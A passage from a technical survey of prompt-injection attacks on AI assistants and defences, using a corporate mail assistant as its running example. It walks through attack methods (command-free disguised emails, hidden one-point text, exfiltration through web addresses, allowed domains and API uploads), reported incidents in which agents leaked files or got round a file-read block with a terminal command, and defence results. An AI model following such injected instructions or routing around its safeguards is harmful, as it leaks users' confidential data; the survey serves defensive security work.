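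Ma and colleagues also found that vague requests are easier to hijack. With PIGuard running on GPT-4o-mini, adapted attacks succeeded 17.3% of the time when the user had spelled out the action and its details, and 54.2% of the time when the user let the content determine the action, for example by asking the assistant to do everything on a to-do list. An attacker can then write the injection as one more item on the list, where a filter for suspicious instructions has little to detect. Designs that restrict the assistant's actions resisted the attacks much better. Employees make the same kind of vague request when they ask a mail assistant to deal with whatever came in overnight, so test suites made up of precise requests will understate the risk.

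Success rates also depend on how the attacks are made. Hofer and colleagues had a language model search for injections that would work across many different user requests. When GPT-5-mini wrote the attacks, 0.4% of attempts on GPT-5 succeeded, compared with 4.7% when GPT-5 wrote them. Attacks that the researchers had optimised on a small open model succeeded less than 2% of the time against GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. A company that tests its assistant with attacks developed on another model may therefore measure a low success rate only because the attacks weren't developed against its own.

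### The software around the model

*INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested assistants that work through a command line on jobs such as fixing bugs and setting up servers. It combined 40 tasks with 56 prepared attacks and ran them on 19 models in isolated containers, for a total of 41,824 attack runs, 26,220 of them without added defences. In the undefended runs, attacks succeeded 19.6% of the time on average according to a language-model judge, and 15.4% according to code that looked for evidence such as stolen files. The judge's success rates for individual models ranged from 3.2% to 41.9%.

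Choosing a model from this ranking would be a mistake. The 3.2% figure is for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but a cost limit often cut its runs short, and Nguyen and colleagues warn against reading the figure as robustness. The code check gave 11.4% for the same model. When the researchers compared their judge with human reviewers, they found that it tended to miss hijacks.

GPT-5's results show why usefulness under attack needs a careful definition. Attacks on it succeeded in 26.3% of runs, yet it finished the user's task in 94.3% of attacked runs, often because it treated the injected instruction as a routine step towards the task. INFUSE counts a hijacked run as useful if the user's task is finished, whereas AgentDojo excludes runs with harmful side effects. A model can therefore score high on INFUSE's definition despite frequent theft, and an employee who gets a good answer has no reason to suspect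 that data was stolen.

Nguyen and colleagues then took 456 combinations of model, task and attack that had ended in a hijack and repeated them in two coding assistants, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. Only 22% succeeded again. Part of that drop is probably chance, since attacks chosen because they worked once won't work every time, even in the original software. But the way a product presents tools and content to the model clearly can matter. VentureBeat reported a larger difference from Anthropic's own tests in February 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, but when it operated programs through a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time.

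### What zero successes in 720 attempts can prove

The best published result for a product comes from the test of coding assistants mentioned earlier, which Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs and described in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Trajectory Labs wrote 72 scenarios that Anthropic had not seen and ran each one ten times. An attack succeeded if the assistant took an action that would have done irreversible harm outside the test, such as leaking sensitive data or committing fraud. The Claude models ran in auto mode, in which software scans what the model reads and checks its actions instead of asking the user to approve each one. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, running in Codex's comparable mode, was hijacked in 42 of 720 attempts (5.83%).

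This is a strong result for the Claude models but weak evidence for auto mode, which had almost nothing left to stop. With the safeguards off, attacks on Claude succeeded 0.09% of the time on average, or twice in 2,160 attempts. A browser test in the system card for Opus 5, the safety document Anthropic published with the model in July 2026, is better evidence about auto mode, although Anthropic ran the test itself. Attacks by professional testers on Claude Mythos 5 succeeded in 29.7% of attempts without safeguards and in none with auto mode.

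Trajectory Labs had optimised its attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model, so the comparison didn't test any product against attacks adapted to it. The results for GPT-5.6 Sol show that the attacks had some force, but they are weak evidence of how well an attacker would do after practising on the current product. The testers also used their own connection to the browser, which left out the protections in each company's browser extension, and OpenAI released a new version of Codex's review mode shortly before Anthropic published the results. Later that August, Willison (2026), in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, passed on a security researcher's report that a different kind of attack often succeeded against auto mode in small samples.

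Even for the attacks in the test, the true success rate could be above zero although all 720 attempts failed. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that all 720 fail is (1 − *p*)^720, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.42%. The test therefore rules out rates above about 0.42% at 95% confidence, but not lower ones. When no attack succeeds, this upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of attempts.

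The attempts were probably not independent, though. If a model recognises an injection on the first run of a scenario, it is likely to recognise it on the other nine. In the extreme case, ten runs give no more information than one, so the test amounts to 72 attempts and the upper limit rises to about 4.1%. If an attacker sent one email to each of an illustrative 10,000 users of the mail assistant, those two limits would correspond to about 42 and 410 hijacked assistants. These figures are upper limits, not estimates. Neither limit covers attacks unlike the ones in the test.

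### When the attacker keeps trying

An attacker who fails can send another email. If each try succeeds with probability *p* and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. For a success rate of 1% and 100 tries, that is 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%. So even a low success rate per try can mean that a persistent attacker will probably succeed.

Real tests give some idea of how well this formula works. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives attack success rates for one attempt and for 100. Anthropic's system card for Opus 5 has similar figures. Some come from a benchmark that grew out of a public competition run by Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in which participants successfully attacked all 13 models. The table compares the formula's prediction with the test results.

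| Model and test | Success per attempt | Attempts | Predicted chance of at least one success | Observed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, injection benchmark | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 17.8% | 200 | Nearly 100% | 78.6% | VentureBeat |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, injection benchmark | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20% | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 5, coding | 0.56% | 200 | 67% | 13 of 40 scenarios (33%) | Anthropic |
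| Claude Opus 5, graphical interface | 0.54% | 200 | 66% | 1 of 14 scenarios (7%) | Anthropic |

The formula predicts too many successes every time, mainly because some scenarios are far easier to attack than others. The last row shows this most clearly. Opus 5 was hijacked in about 15 of 2,800 attempts, an average of 0.54%. All of those successes were in one of the 14 scenarios, where the success rate was therefore about 7.5%. In each of the other 13, all 200 attempts failed.

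The two Opus 5 rows also have nearly the same success rate per attempt, but the attacker broke a third of the coding scenarios and only one of the scenarios with the graphical interface. Readers therefore need both the success rate per attempt and the share of scenarios broken. Hofer and colleagues' best attack on GPT-5 succeeded in only 4.7% of attempts, but it broke 30% of the pairs of task and attacker's goal at least once over four rounds of optimisation.

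The formula can also underestimate how fast the risk grows, because an attacker who learns from each failure has a better chance on the next try. A company that notices the early attempts and blocks the sender reduces the number of tries. Anthropic points out that its tests favour attackers, since a real attacker usually can't practise on the target's exact setup, and repeated attempts make detection more likely.

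The 10,000 employees in the earlier mass-mailing example all use the same model with the same settings, so an email that hijacks one assistant will probably hijack many. The ten victims in that example are an average across mailings. Most mailings might hijack no assistants, and an occasional one might hijack hundreds.

### A minimum test for the mail assistant

The company should test a copy of the whole product, with the live model, filters, tools and settings, on accounts filled with invented mail and files. The advertised model may not be the one that answers. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 says that a safety filter can pass some requests to the older Opus 4.8, and that Anthropic tested for injections with that fallback in place. Which model answers can matter, since attackers in the coding test succeeded in 7.03% of attempts against Opus 4.8, compared with 0.56% against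 Opus 5.

A small version of the test could go as follows (the numbers are illustrative).

1. Write ten requests that employees really make, including a few vague ones such as "sort out my inbox". Run them without attacks, with the defences on and then off, and record how many the assistant completes.
2. Write a code check for each of the seven paths in the table. For the paths through images, links and web pages, the check is whether a test server receives a planted marker. For the false invoice item, it is whether the attacker's account number appears in the summary. The memory path needs a second conversation, because the harm comes later.
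3. Run published injections along every path. A success here reveals a serious weakness, while a clean result means very little.
4. Have a language model rewrite the failed injections after learning only whether each one worked. Hofer and colleagues needed about 0.6 hours for a search of this kind on a single task, so the cost is modest. Then give the same job to people who know exactly which defences are in place.
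5. Report successes, attempts and distinct scenarios for each path separately, along with usefulness with and without attack.

With five wordings for each combination of path and request, the company gets 7 × 10 × 5 = 350 attempts. If none succeeds and the attempts are roughly independent, the upper limit on the average success rate is about 0.9%. But each path gets only 50 attempts, so the limit for any one path is 5.8%. Lowering that to 1% takes about 300 attempts per path, or 2,100 in all, and they need to be different scenarios because repeating the same ones adds little information. These limits apply only to attacks like the ones the company tried. If the human testers succeed even once, the path they used is open, regardless of how many earlier attempts failed.

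A result also goes out of date when the product changes. In Anthropic's browser test without safeguards, attacks succeeded in 0.93% of attempts against Claude Sonnet 5 and 29.7% against Mythos 5, a model of the same generation. If the vendor replaces the model behind the mail assistant, the company has to run the test again.

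## Hardening the model and filtering what it reads

Developers can harden an assistant by marking fetched text as data, training the model to keep to the user's task, screening text before the model acts on it, and checking what caused an action before the software carries it out.

### Marking untrusted text

The software around the model keeps track of which text the user typed and which text came from a tool. Spotlighting, a technique from 2024, shows the model this difference. The software alters all fetched text in a recognisable way, for example by putting a special character between the words, and the developer instructs the model to treat text altered this way as information and never as a command. A related technique, sandwiching, repeats the user's request after the fetched text so that the attacker's text isn't the last thing the model reads.

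In *AttriGuard*'s comparison of defences on AgentDojo (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), spotlighting added little delay but also gave very little protection. It added about a second to tasks that took Gemini 2.5 Flash 11.5 seconds on average. Across four fixed attacks, the average attack success rate rose from 16.9% to 18.3% on that model and fell from 15.5% to 14.1% on Llama 3.3 70B.

Marking text works only if the model follows the instruction about how to treat it. An attacker can disguise an injection as urgent data that the assistant must process for its current task, so that the model acts on the text even though it is correctly marked. This fits Ye and colleagues' finding that a model's internal activity reflects how text sounds more than which tags surround it.

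### Training the model to keep to the user's task

Training can teach a model to distinguish instructions from data. StruQ, an early method, uses reserved tokens to separate the developer's instructions from the data, and the software deletes those tokens from any text an outsider wrote. StruQ then trains the model on examples in which the data contains instructions and the correct answer ignores them. SecAlign, a later method, trains the model to prefer an answer that serves the user over one that obeys the injection in the same input.

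StruQ and SecAlign can make a model much less useful. He, Zhu and colleagues found that both defenses stopped every fixed attack tested on a small Llama model, but the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 35.3% to 17.6% with StruQ and 23.5% with SecAlign. A successor, Meta SecAlign, instead raised the share for Llama 3.3 70B from 59.8% to 78.3%, largely because the extra training also taught the model to write tool calls without formatting errors. Adaptive attacks still succeeded against Meta SecAlign in 24.6% of scenarios.

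*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) traces such failures to the attacks used in training. A model trained on a few templates learns to recognise those templates. Having another model generate the training attacks doesn't solve this by itself, because an attacker rewarded only for success finds one trick that works and repeats it. Training a defence on such attacks raised the success rate of another family of attacks, which the defence had not seen, from 25.7% to 30.7%.

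The RETA method has two stages. In the first, an attacking model writes injections against an unprotected model. It earns a reward for each success and a further reward for using a strategy unlike those already found. To measure novelty, the software keeps a dictionary of known strategies and updates it every 50 training steps. In the second stage, the researchers train the defended model on the successful attacks. Before each tool call, the defended model writes out its reasoning. It should point out any text intended to redirect it and confirm that the planned call follows from the user's request alone. It earns rewards for avoiding the attacker's task, finishing the user's task and reasoning properly.

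The table gives their results for Qwen3-4B, a small open model. The fixed attacks cover 420 cases. The adaptive column averages six attacks on 40 cases that the researchers picked because the unprotected model was vulnerable in them, so the two columns are not directly comparable.

| Defence | Success of fixed attacks | Success of adaptive attacks | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.3% | 32.1% | 61.9% |
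| Spotlighting | 29.1% | 28.3% | 57.7% |
| Sandwiching | 17.1% | 16.3% | 60.8% |
| PIGuard (filter) | 3.3% | 33.8% | 63.9% |
| MELON (second run) | 3.9% | 20.8% | 54.6% |
| Meta SecAlign (training) | 3.5% | 12.5% | 64.9% |
| RETA (training) | 2.9% | 2.9% | 60.8% |

RETA's average of 2.92% corresponds to 7 successful attacks in 240 attempts. On a second model, Llama 3.1 8B, the average was 3.75%, or 9 in 240. Meta SecAlign allowed 12 there, so RETA's advantage on that model could be chance, though it is clear on the first. Under adaptive attack on Qwen3-4B, RETA completed 55.8% of the users' tasks, compared with 69.2% for Meta SecAlign.

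In several of the attacks that still succeeded, the model wrote that the injected request was untrusted but called the tool that carried it out anyway. RETA's rewards score the reasoning and the final outcome separately, so training never directly penalizes a mismatch between the two. In other failures, the model was overcautious and refused to use tool output that the user's task depended on.

RETA slows every action because the model has to write out its reasoning, and only someone who can train the model can use it. A company that buys its model from a vendor has to rely on the vendor's training. The tests by He, Wang and colleagues used only single sessions, so the results don't cover the mail assistant's memory path.

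### Screening content before the model acts on it

A content classifier is a smaller model trained on examples of injections and of ordinary text. The software passes each email or web page to the classifier, which returns a score. If the score is above a threshold, the software removes the text or stops the task. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more legitimate email.

Some newer filters instead prompt an ordinary language model to delete injected instructions. He, Zhu and colleagues found that one such filter held the success rate of fixed attacks on Gemini 2.5 Flash to about 0.5%. The share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 57.6% to 54.3% with this filter and to 34.8% with PIGuard, though this filter nearly doubled the time per task. Attackers who could adapt beat it in 29.5% of scenarios and PIGuard in 52.5%.

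Attackers get past classifiers by avoiding whatever the training examples have in common, which is usually that they contain commands. In one attack that He, Wang and colleagues found by automated search, the injection contains no command and mentions the attacker's goal in passing, as something already agreed on in a meeting. The filter's designers could add such examples to the training data, but ordinary office mail is full of similar sentences, and a filter that blocks them will also block a lot of real work.

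A probe is a classifier that uses the model's internal activity instead of the text. In *Your Agent is More Brittle Than You Think*, Zhu, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained a simple one on activity recorded from runs that ended in a hijack and runs that did not. On Qwen3-14B, a probe applied as soon as the tool's result arrived caught 97.1% of hijacks, with false alarms on 5% of harmless runs. Applied while the model was writing its tool call, it caught only 53%. Across nine open models, the early probe caught between 86% and 100% of hijacks.

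These results are impressive for a method that adds almost no delay, but the test was easy. The probe was trained and tested on runs of the same four kinds of attack on the same simulated bank, and nobody tried to evade it. A probe also needs access to the model's internals, which vendors of closed models don't give their customers.

False alarms matter too. Suppose 10,000 employees each ask the mail assistant for one summary a day, and ten of those summaries include a real attack. A probe with these error rates would raise about 510 alarms a day, about 500 of them false. If every alarm stopped the summary, employees would soon ask the company to switch the probe off.

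### Instructions that become readable later

A filter can only check text in the form it receives. In August 2026, researchers at the security company Adversa AI described an attack on Grok, xAI's assistant, that exploited this limit. According to SecurityWeek's *Encrypted Prompts Bypass AI Safety Guardrails in Grok and Gemini*, a web page contained an encrypted passage and instructions to decrypt it. Grok's filters found nothing harmful because the passage was still encrypted. Grok then decrypted it in its own code environment.

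The result was readable instructions, which reached the model as the output of its own tool. The researchers argue that this gave the text credibility it would not have had on the web page. Grok followed the instructions, put private data from the session into a web address and opened it. SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* (2026) adds that the instructions had Grok treat the user's data as if it were a decryption key.

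Encryption is an extreme example of how a model can end up working with text that no filter has checked. The same can happen when an assistant unpacks an archive, reads the text in a picture, translates a document or joins two halves of a sentence from different files. The obvious fix is to screen the output of every tool, including the code environment, and to treat anything computed from untrusted content as untrusted. The filter would then have checked the instructions Grok decrypted, though they would have had the same chance of getting past it as ordinary text. This fix doesn't help if the model works out a simple code in its own reasoning, because there is no tool output to screen.

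This exact attack would fail against the mail assistant for as long as it can't run code.

### Checking what caused an action

The filters above try to recognise malicious text. Another approach tests, when the model proposes a tool call, whether the user's request or the fetched content caused it.

MELON detects injections by running the assistant a second time with the user's request hidden. If the assistant still makes the same tool call, the call can't be for the user, so MELON treats it as the result of an injection. An attacker can evade this check with an injection that takes effect only when the user's real request is present, because the malicious call then doesn't appear in the second run.

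AttriGuard, which He, Zhu and colleagues published in March 2026, reverses the test. It keeps the user's request and weakens the fetched content:

1. The model proposes a tool call in the normal way, and the software holds it back.
2. A second language model rewrites the fetched content. It turns code-like structures into plain sentences and changes "you should send the report" into a statement that the text recommends sending it. The strictest setting also weakens any claim that a step is necessary.
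3. The software gives the assistant's model the same request and the same history of actions, but with the rewritten content, and records which tool calls it proposes now.
4. If the original call appears again with the same details, the software carries it out. If the tool is the same but the details differ, another model judges whether the call still fits the user's request. If the tool doesn't appear at all, the software blocks the call and tells the assistant to continue with the user's task.

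The rewritten content is used only for this comparison, so the assistant still has exact names and amounts for its tasks. In tests where the assistant worked from the rewritten content alone, it completed noticeably fewer tasks.

AttriGuard stopped every fixed attack. The researchers then gave an automated attacker a description of the defence, feedback on what it had blocked and 200 tries at each of 61 scenarios. The attacker succeeded in 6.56% of scenarios on Gemini 2.5 Flash and 9.84% on Llama 3.3 70B. Against MELON, another defence, the same attacker succeeded in 81.97% on Gemini. Allowing 500 tries raised the success rate against MELON to 90.16% but didn't raise the rate against AttriGuard.

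With the defence, an average task took about three times as long, rising from 11.5 to 32.4 seconds on Gemini. These times come from a milder rewriting setting than the one used against adaptive attacks. Llama also completed about 20% fewer long travel-booking tasks, because the second run often differed from the first for harmless reasons.

Every successful adaptive attack aimed to make the assistant visit a particular website. The attacker only had to mention in the injection that the site had more information, which made a visit look like a sensible step in the user's task. This is a concern for the mail assistant because opening a web page is also a way to send data out. But a visit alone leaks little. To steal data, the attacker would also have to get private text into the address, which is harder to pass off as part of the task.

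AttriGuard also checks only tool calls. He, Zhu and colleagues left out attacks that need no tool, so their results don't cover an attack that puts a false invoice item in a summary.

*AgentSentry* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar comparison but cleans the suspect content and lets the assistant continue, instead of only blocking the call. In the main tests, no attack succeeded, and the false alarm rate was 2.06% to 5.15%, depending on the model.

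### Why vague requests are harder to protect

RETA and AttriGuard both compare an action with the user's request, which works only if the request settles what the assistant should do. Ma and colleagues sorted AgentDojo's tasks by how much the user leaves open:

- In a fully specified task, the user gives the action and all its details, such as changing an address to one written out in the request.
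- In a task with open details, the user names the action but leaves something to the content. Paying the bill in a certain file is an example, since the file contains the amount and the recipient.
- In a task with an open action, such as working through a to-do list, the content determines what happens.

The earlier figures for vague and precise requests came from an assistant with the PIGuard filter, but the gap also exists without any defence. Fixed attacks on an unprotected GPT-4o-mini succeeded in 87.5% of cases with an open action, compared with 63.9% and 43.3% in the other two categories.

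He, Zhu and colleagues excluded the purest cases of this kind from their tests, reasoning that the user really has handed over the decision. That is fair for a research paper, but a company can't exclude these cases so easily, because its employees will make such requests whether or not a defence covers them. Having the assistant ask employees what they mean may not solve the problem either, since Ma and colleagues cite an experiment in which agents became much easier to hijack while seeking clarification.

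### One email and four defences

Suppose the mail assistant has a filter, spotlighting, a model trained like RETA and a check like AttriGuard. An attacker who wants a confidential contract writes an email about a routine supplier review. The email contains no commands, but it mentions that an outside auditor receives a copy of the contract as part of the review. The events described next are plausible but do not come from a test.

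1. The filter compares the email with the injections in its training data. A crude order to ignore the user would score high, but this email resembles the rest of the purchasing department's mail and passes.
2. The software marks the email as data. This is correct, and it doesn't help much, because the attacker has written the email as data.
3. The trained model checks whether sending the contract follows from the request. If the employee asked for a summary, it doesn't, and the model should leave the contract alone. If the employee asked the assistant to deal with supplier mail, sending a document may look like part of the job.
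4. The check reruns the model with a more neutral version of the email. After a request for a summary, the model probably won't propose sending anything, so the software would block a call that had slipped through the third step. After the vaguer request, the model may well propose the same call again, and the contract goes out.

With the vague request, one email gets past all four defences. The first two fail because of how the attacker worded the email, and the last two because of how the employee worded the request.

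### Why the protection doesn't multiply

Multiplying the failure rates of several defences gives their combined failure rate only if an attack that gets past one defence is no more likely than any other attack to get past the next. If so, four defences that each let through 10% of attacks would together let through 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one attack in 10,000.

Suppose instead that a company tests its four defences with 1,000 malicious emails, of which 900 are crude and 100 look like routine business (all numbers are illustrative). Each defence stops 99% of the crude emails but only 10% of the disguised ones. Tested alone, each lets through 9 crude emails and 90 disguised ones, or 9.9% of the total. Together, the four let through almost no crude emails but about 66 disguised ones (100 × 0.9⁴), far more than the total of about 0.1 emails we would expect from multiplying the four 9.9% rates.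 An attacker who notices this will send only disguised emails, and about 66% of them will succeed.

Adding a fifth defence of the same kind would only reduce the 66 to 59. Replacing one of the four with a defence that stops 90% of the disguised emails would reduce it to about 7. A new defence helps much more if it stops attacks that the existing ones miss.

Real defences do appear to share weaknesses. In *CODEL*, Yang, Ou and colleagues (2026) rewrote 48 attacks from AgentDojo by hand. They kept the attacker's goal, the target tool and the place of the injection, but made the goal part of a plausible workflow, with several reasonable steps before the harmful one. The same rewrites raised the success rate from 6.2% to 20.8% against Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, and also weakened two separate screening systems, with the rate rising from 8.3% to 54.2% against the TSGuard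 guardrail and from 14.6% to 33.3% against the PIGuard classifier.

Yang and colleagues tested the three defences separately, so their results don't show how many attacks would have beaten all three. The rates correspond to 10, 26 and 16 of the 48 attacks getting through. If the failures were independent, about 2 attacks would get past all three defences, and if they overlapped as much as possible, 10 would. A company can measure the overlap in its own defences by running the same attacks against them one at a time and then together.

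He, Wang and colleagues think the overlap arises because marking, filtering, MELON's comparison and earlier kinds of training all depend on whether fetched text looks or behaves like a known injection, and the attacker controls that text. RETA and AttriGuard use the user's request as their reference point because the attacker can't change it. Adding one of them to a filter should therefore help more than adding a second filter, although they share the weakness of working less well when the request is vague.

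### Defences that make hijacks easier

A defence can also do worse than nothing. Zhu and colleagues tested six simple ones on a simulated bank, with 576 combinations of user task, attacker goal and attack style. Without a defence, attackers hijacked Qwen3-14B in 81.94% of cases. The rate rose with every one of the six:

| Defence added to Qwen3-14B | Hijack rate |
|---|---|
| None | 81.94% |
| Sandwiching | 82.99% |
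| Language model as judge | 83.85% |
| Warning in the prompt | 86.28% |
| Keyword filter | 86.46% |
| Paraphrasing the fetched text | 86.81% |
| Spotlighting | 88.72% |

The increase of six cases with sandwiching could easily be chance, but the increase of 39 with spotlighting is harder to dismiss. All six defences also raised the rate on Qwen2.5-14B, although attackers already succeeded 97.4% of the time, which left little room for an increase. Zhu and colleagues attribute the effect to the added material distracting the model. For instance, a long explanation of how to treat suspicious text might draw the model's attention to that text.

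These were open models of modest size that were hijacked far more often than the best current products, so the result may not carry over to a stronger model. A defence's effect also seems to depend on the model it protects, since He, Wang and colleagues found that spotlighting and sandwiching reduced attacks on Qwen3-4B. Before the company adds spotlighting to its mail assistant, it should run the disguised emails through the assistant with and without spotlighting, and leave spotlighting out if the hijack rate doesn't fall.

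## Limiting the assistant by design

The disguised supplier email could get past all four defences. Another approach is to assume that some emails like it will hijack the model, and to use ordinary code to limit what the model can then read, send or change.

### Giving the assistant less to misuse

Under the principle of least privilege, which Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out in 1975, a program should have only the access its job requires. The mail assistant violates this principle because it always has all of the employee's permissions, even when the employee only wants a summary.

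The company could instead give the assistant a credential that lets it read mail but not send it. The mail server would then reject any attempt to send, whichever tool or script made it. A credential can also cover only one folder or one day's mail, and it can expire after an hour. The company can also keep private data and web browsing in separate sessions, so that a malicious page can only hijack a session with no access to mail, files or memory. That session could still leak the employee's question, which may be confidential.

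For the mail assistant, the permissions might look like this (an illustrative design):

| What the employee wants | What the assistant can read | What it can do | What an attacker could still achieve |
|---|---|---|---|
| A summary of new mail | Mail from the past day | Write plain text, without images or links | A false item in the summary |
| A reply to a colleague | That conversation, and files both people can open | Send to people already in the conversation | Misleading text in the reply |
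| An answer from the web | Web pages only | Open pages and write an answer | A wrong answer, or a leak of the question |

The software has to choose the row before the model reads any untrusted content, so that the content can't influence the choice. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) tested a simple version of this on AgentDojo, the benchmark of simulated workplaces. The model picked the tools it would need from the user's request alone, and the software disabled the rest. With GPT-4o, successful attacks fell from 152 to 20. Half of those 20 were in the simulated bank, probably because many ordinary banking tasks need the same payment tool that the attacker wants to use.

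A restriction also has to cover every route to the same data. Antigravity, Google's code editor with a built-in AI agent, stops the agent's file-reading tool from opening certain private files by default. In PromptArmor's *Google Antigravity Exfiltrates Data*, this block stopped the agent from reading a file of passwords and keys, so the agent printed the file with a terminal command instead. If the agent's account on the computer had lacked permission to open the file, both attempts would have failed.

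### How lists of permitted domains fail

The rest of the Antigravity attack, which Willison (2025) relayed in November, got around a second limit, a list of the only domains the agent's browser could open. A user gave the agent a link to an online guide for connecting to an accounting product. Following instructions in one-point type in the guide, the agent added the stolen keys and some code to the end of a web address and opened that address in its browser. The browser allowed this because Google's default list included webhook.site, where anyone can create an address and read every request sent to it.

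Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work, had a similar gap when Anthropic released it in January 2026. Cowork runs code in a virtual machine (a simulated computer) and blocks that machine's connections to almost all outside domains. One exception was Anthropic's own API, which other programs use to access Claude.

PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* describes a user who connected Cowork to a folder of confidential property documents and uploaded a file with hidden instructions. The instructions included a key to the attacker's Anthropic account, which Claude used to upload a loan document to Anthropic's file storage. The attacker could then ask Claude questions about the document from that account. Cowork never asked the user for approval. PromptArmor used Claude Haiku, a smaller model, for this demonstration, but the stronger Opus 4.5 also uploaded customer records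 in a separate test.

The security researcher Johann Rehberger had already reported the flaw in Claude's chat product. According to PromptArmor, Anthropic had acknowledged it but not fixed it. Apostol (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection* that, after the Cowork demonstration, Anthropic was preparing an update to the virtual machine.

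Anthropic's list controlled which company received a file but not whose account it went into. For any service with accounts, the rule needs to specify both. Software outside the virtual machine could, for example, attach the user's key to every upload and reject requests that carry a different one. Lists of permitted email recipients have a similar weakness. If the mail assistant can write only to internal addresses, but one of them automatically forwards its mail to an outside contractor, the assistant's messages can still reach the contractor.

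### OpenAI's rule for opening web addresses

OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) gives two reasons against relying on a list of trusted sites. A trusted site may redirect the request elsewhere, as a Teams address did in the EchoLeak attack on Microsoft's Copilot. A strict list also produces so many warnings that people learn to click through them.

OpenAI's rule, published in January 2026, applies to exact web addresses rather than whole sites. OpenAI runs a crawler that records public web addresses, much as a search engine does, and has no access to users' conversations or accounts. Before an agent opens an address automatically, the software checks whether the crawler has already recorded that exact address. If it has, the address is unlikely to contain this user's private data, because it existed independently of the conversation. If it hasn't, the software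 either directs the agent to try another site or warns the user before opening the address. OpenAI applies the same check to its Atlas browser and its Deep Research tool.

This rule would have stopped the Antigravity leak because, although the domain was on the list, the crawler would not have encountered an address ending in one user's keys. It would not have stopped the Cowork leak, since the stolen file was in the body of an upload to the same address every customer uses.

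The rule, as OpenAI describes it, also doesn't prevent an agent from leaking information through its choice of pages. In the attack on Claude's web tool described earlier, each link stood for a letter. Suppose an attacker publishes 32 such pages and waits for the crawler to record them. Every address would then pass the check, but the attacker would learn five bits of information, or about one letter, from each visit by seeing which page the agent chose. OpenAI promises only to prevent quiet leaks through the address itself, and says the rule doesn't make a page's content trustworthy.

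The rule also inconveniences some honest users, because OpenAI asks them to confirm every link to websites that have opted out of its catalogue.

### Keeping the planner away from the email

The limits so far apply to an assistant in which one model both reads the email and decides what to do. In 2023 Willison proposed splitting these jobs between two models. A privileged model sees the user's request and can call tools, but never reads untrusted content. A quarantined model reads that content but has no tools. Ordinary software stores the quarantined model's answer under a label, such as "address 1". The privileged model can write "send the report to address 1" without seeing the address, and the software fills it in when it makes the call.

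Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, place this dual-model design among six patterns. They doubt that a general-purpose assistant can be reliably safe with current models, and instead ask what a more restricted one can do. In their view, once an assistant has read untrusted content, it should be impossible for that content to trigger an action with harmful effects. Three of the simpler patterns would suit parts of a mail assistant:

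- **Action selector.** The model translates a request into one of a fixed set of actions and never sees the result. Untrusted content can't influence it, but the assistant can do little more than a menu could.
- **Plan, then execute.** The model lists its tool calls before reading anything. If the user asks it to send today's schedule to the boss, a malicious calendar entry can change the text of the message but not the recipient.
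- **Map-reduce.** A separate, isolated model reads each document and returns something very short, such as whether it is an invoice. A malicious document can get itself counted as an invoice but can't affect how the assistant treats the others.

Another pattern removes the user's words before the model writes its answer. It is meant for chatbots whose users may be attackers, so it matters less here. The last two of the six patterns are the dual-model design and its extension into full programs.

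Deciding in advance only which tools an assistant will use gives weak protection. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe an assistant that has committed to two harmless-looking commands, one to find files and one to move them. An injection can still make it find sensitive files and move them to a public drive, so code also needs to control the arguments of each call.

### CaMeL and the file Bob asked for

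*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) presents CaMeL, a system that limits the assistant by using two models and an interpreter, which is ordinary software. The privileged model turns the user's request into a short, fixed program, and the interpreter runs it line by line. The interpreter tags each value with its sources and who may read it, and checks these tags against the company's rules before every tool call.

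Suppose an employee tells the mail assistant, "Send the file Bob asked for to the address in his message." The privileged model sees only that sentence and might write this program, simplified here:

```
message = latest_mail(sender="Bob")
name    = ask_quarantined("Which file does he want?", message)
address = ask_quarantined("Where should it go?", message)
file    = find_file(name)
send_mail(to=address, attachment=file)
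```

The interpreter fetches the message and tags it as untrusted. The quarantined model extracts a file name and an address from it. The interpreter tags both as untrusted too, because they come from the message. The file's tag lists the people who may open it. Before running the last line, the interpreter checks whether the recipient is on that list.

An attacker might get text into Bob's message, perhaps through an older email quoted at the bottom. If that text says to forward all invoices and delete the inbox, the assistant does neither, because the program has no line for either action. The privileged model could have written such a line, but it never receives the text.

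But the attacker can still change the two answers. The quarantined model may return the name of a confidential contract and the attacker's own address. The program then runs as written, but with the wrong file and recipient, and only the check before the last line can stop the email. The interpreter blocks it if the contract's tag lists only people in the purchasing department, but sends it if the tag allows anyone to read the contract or if the company never wrote a rule limiting who can receive it.

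Even a well-written rule would miss some changes. The attacker could make the quarantined model pick an outdated price list that Bob is allowed to see, and the assistant would send it to the right person. The rule can also hold up legitimate requests. If Bob works for a supplier and nobody has recorded that he may read the file, the interpreter treats his address like the attacker's, and the employee has to approve the email.

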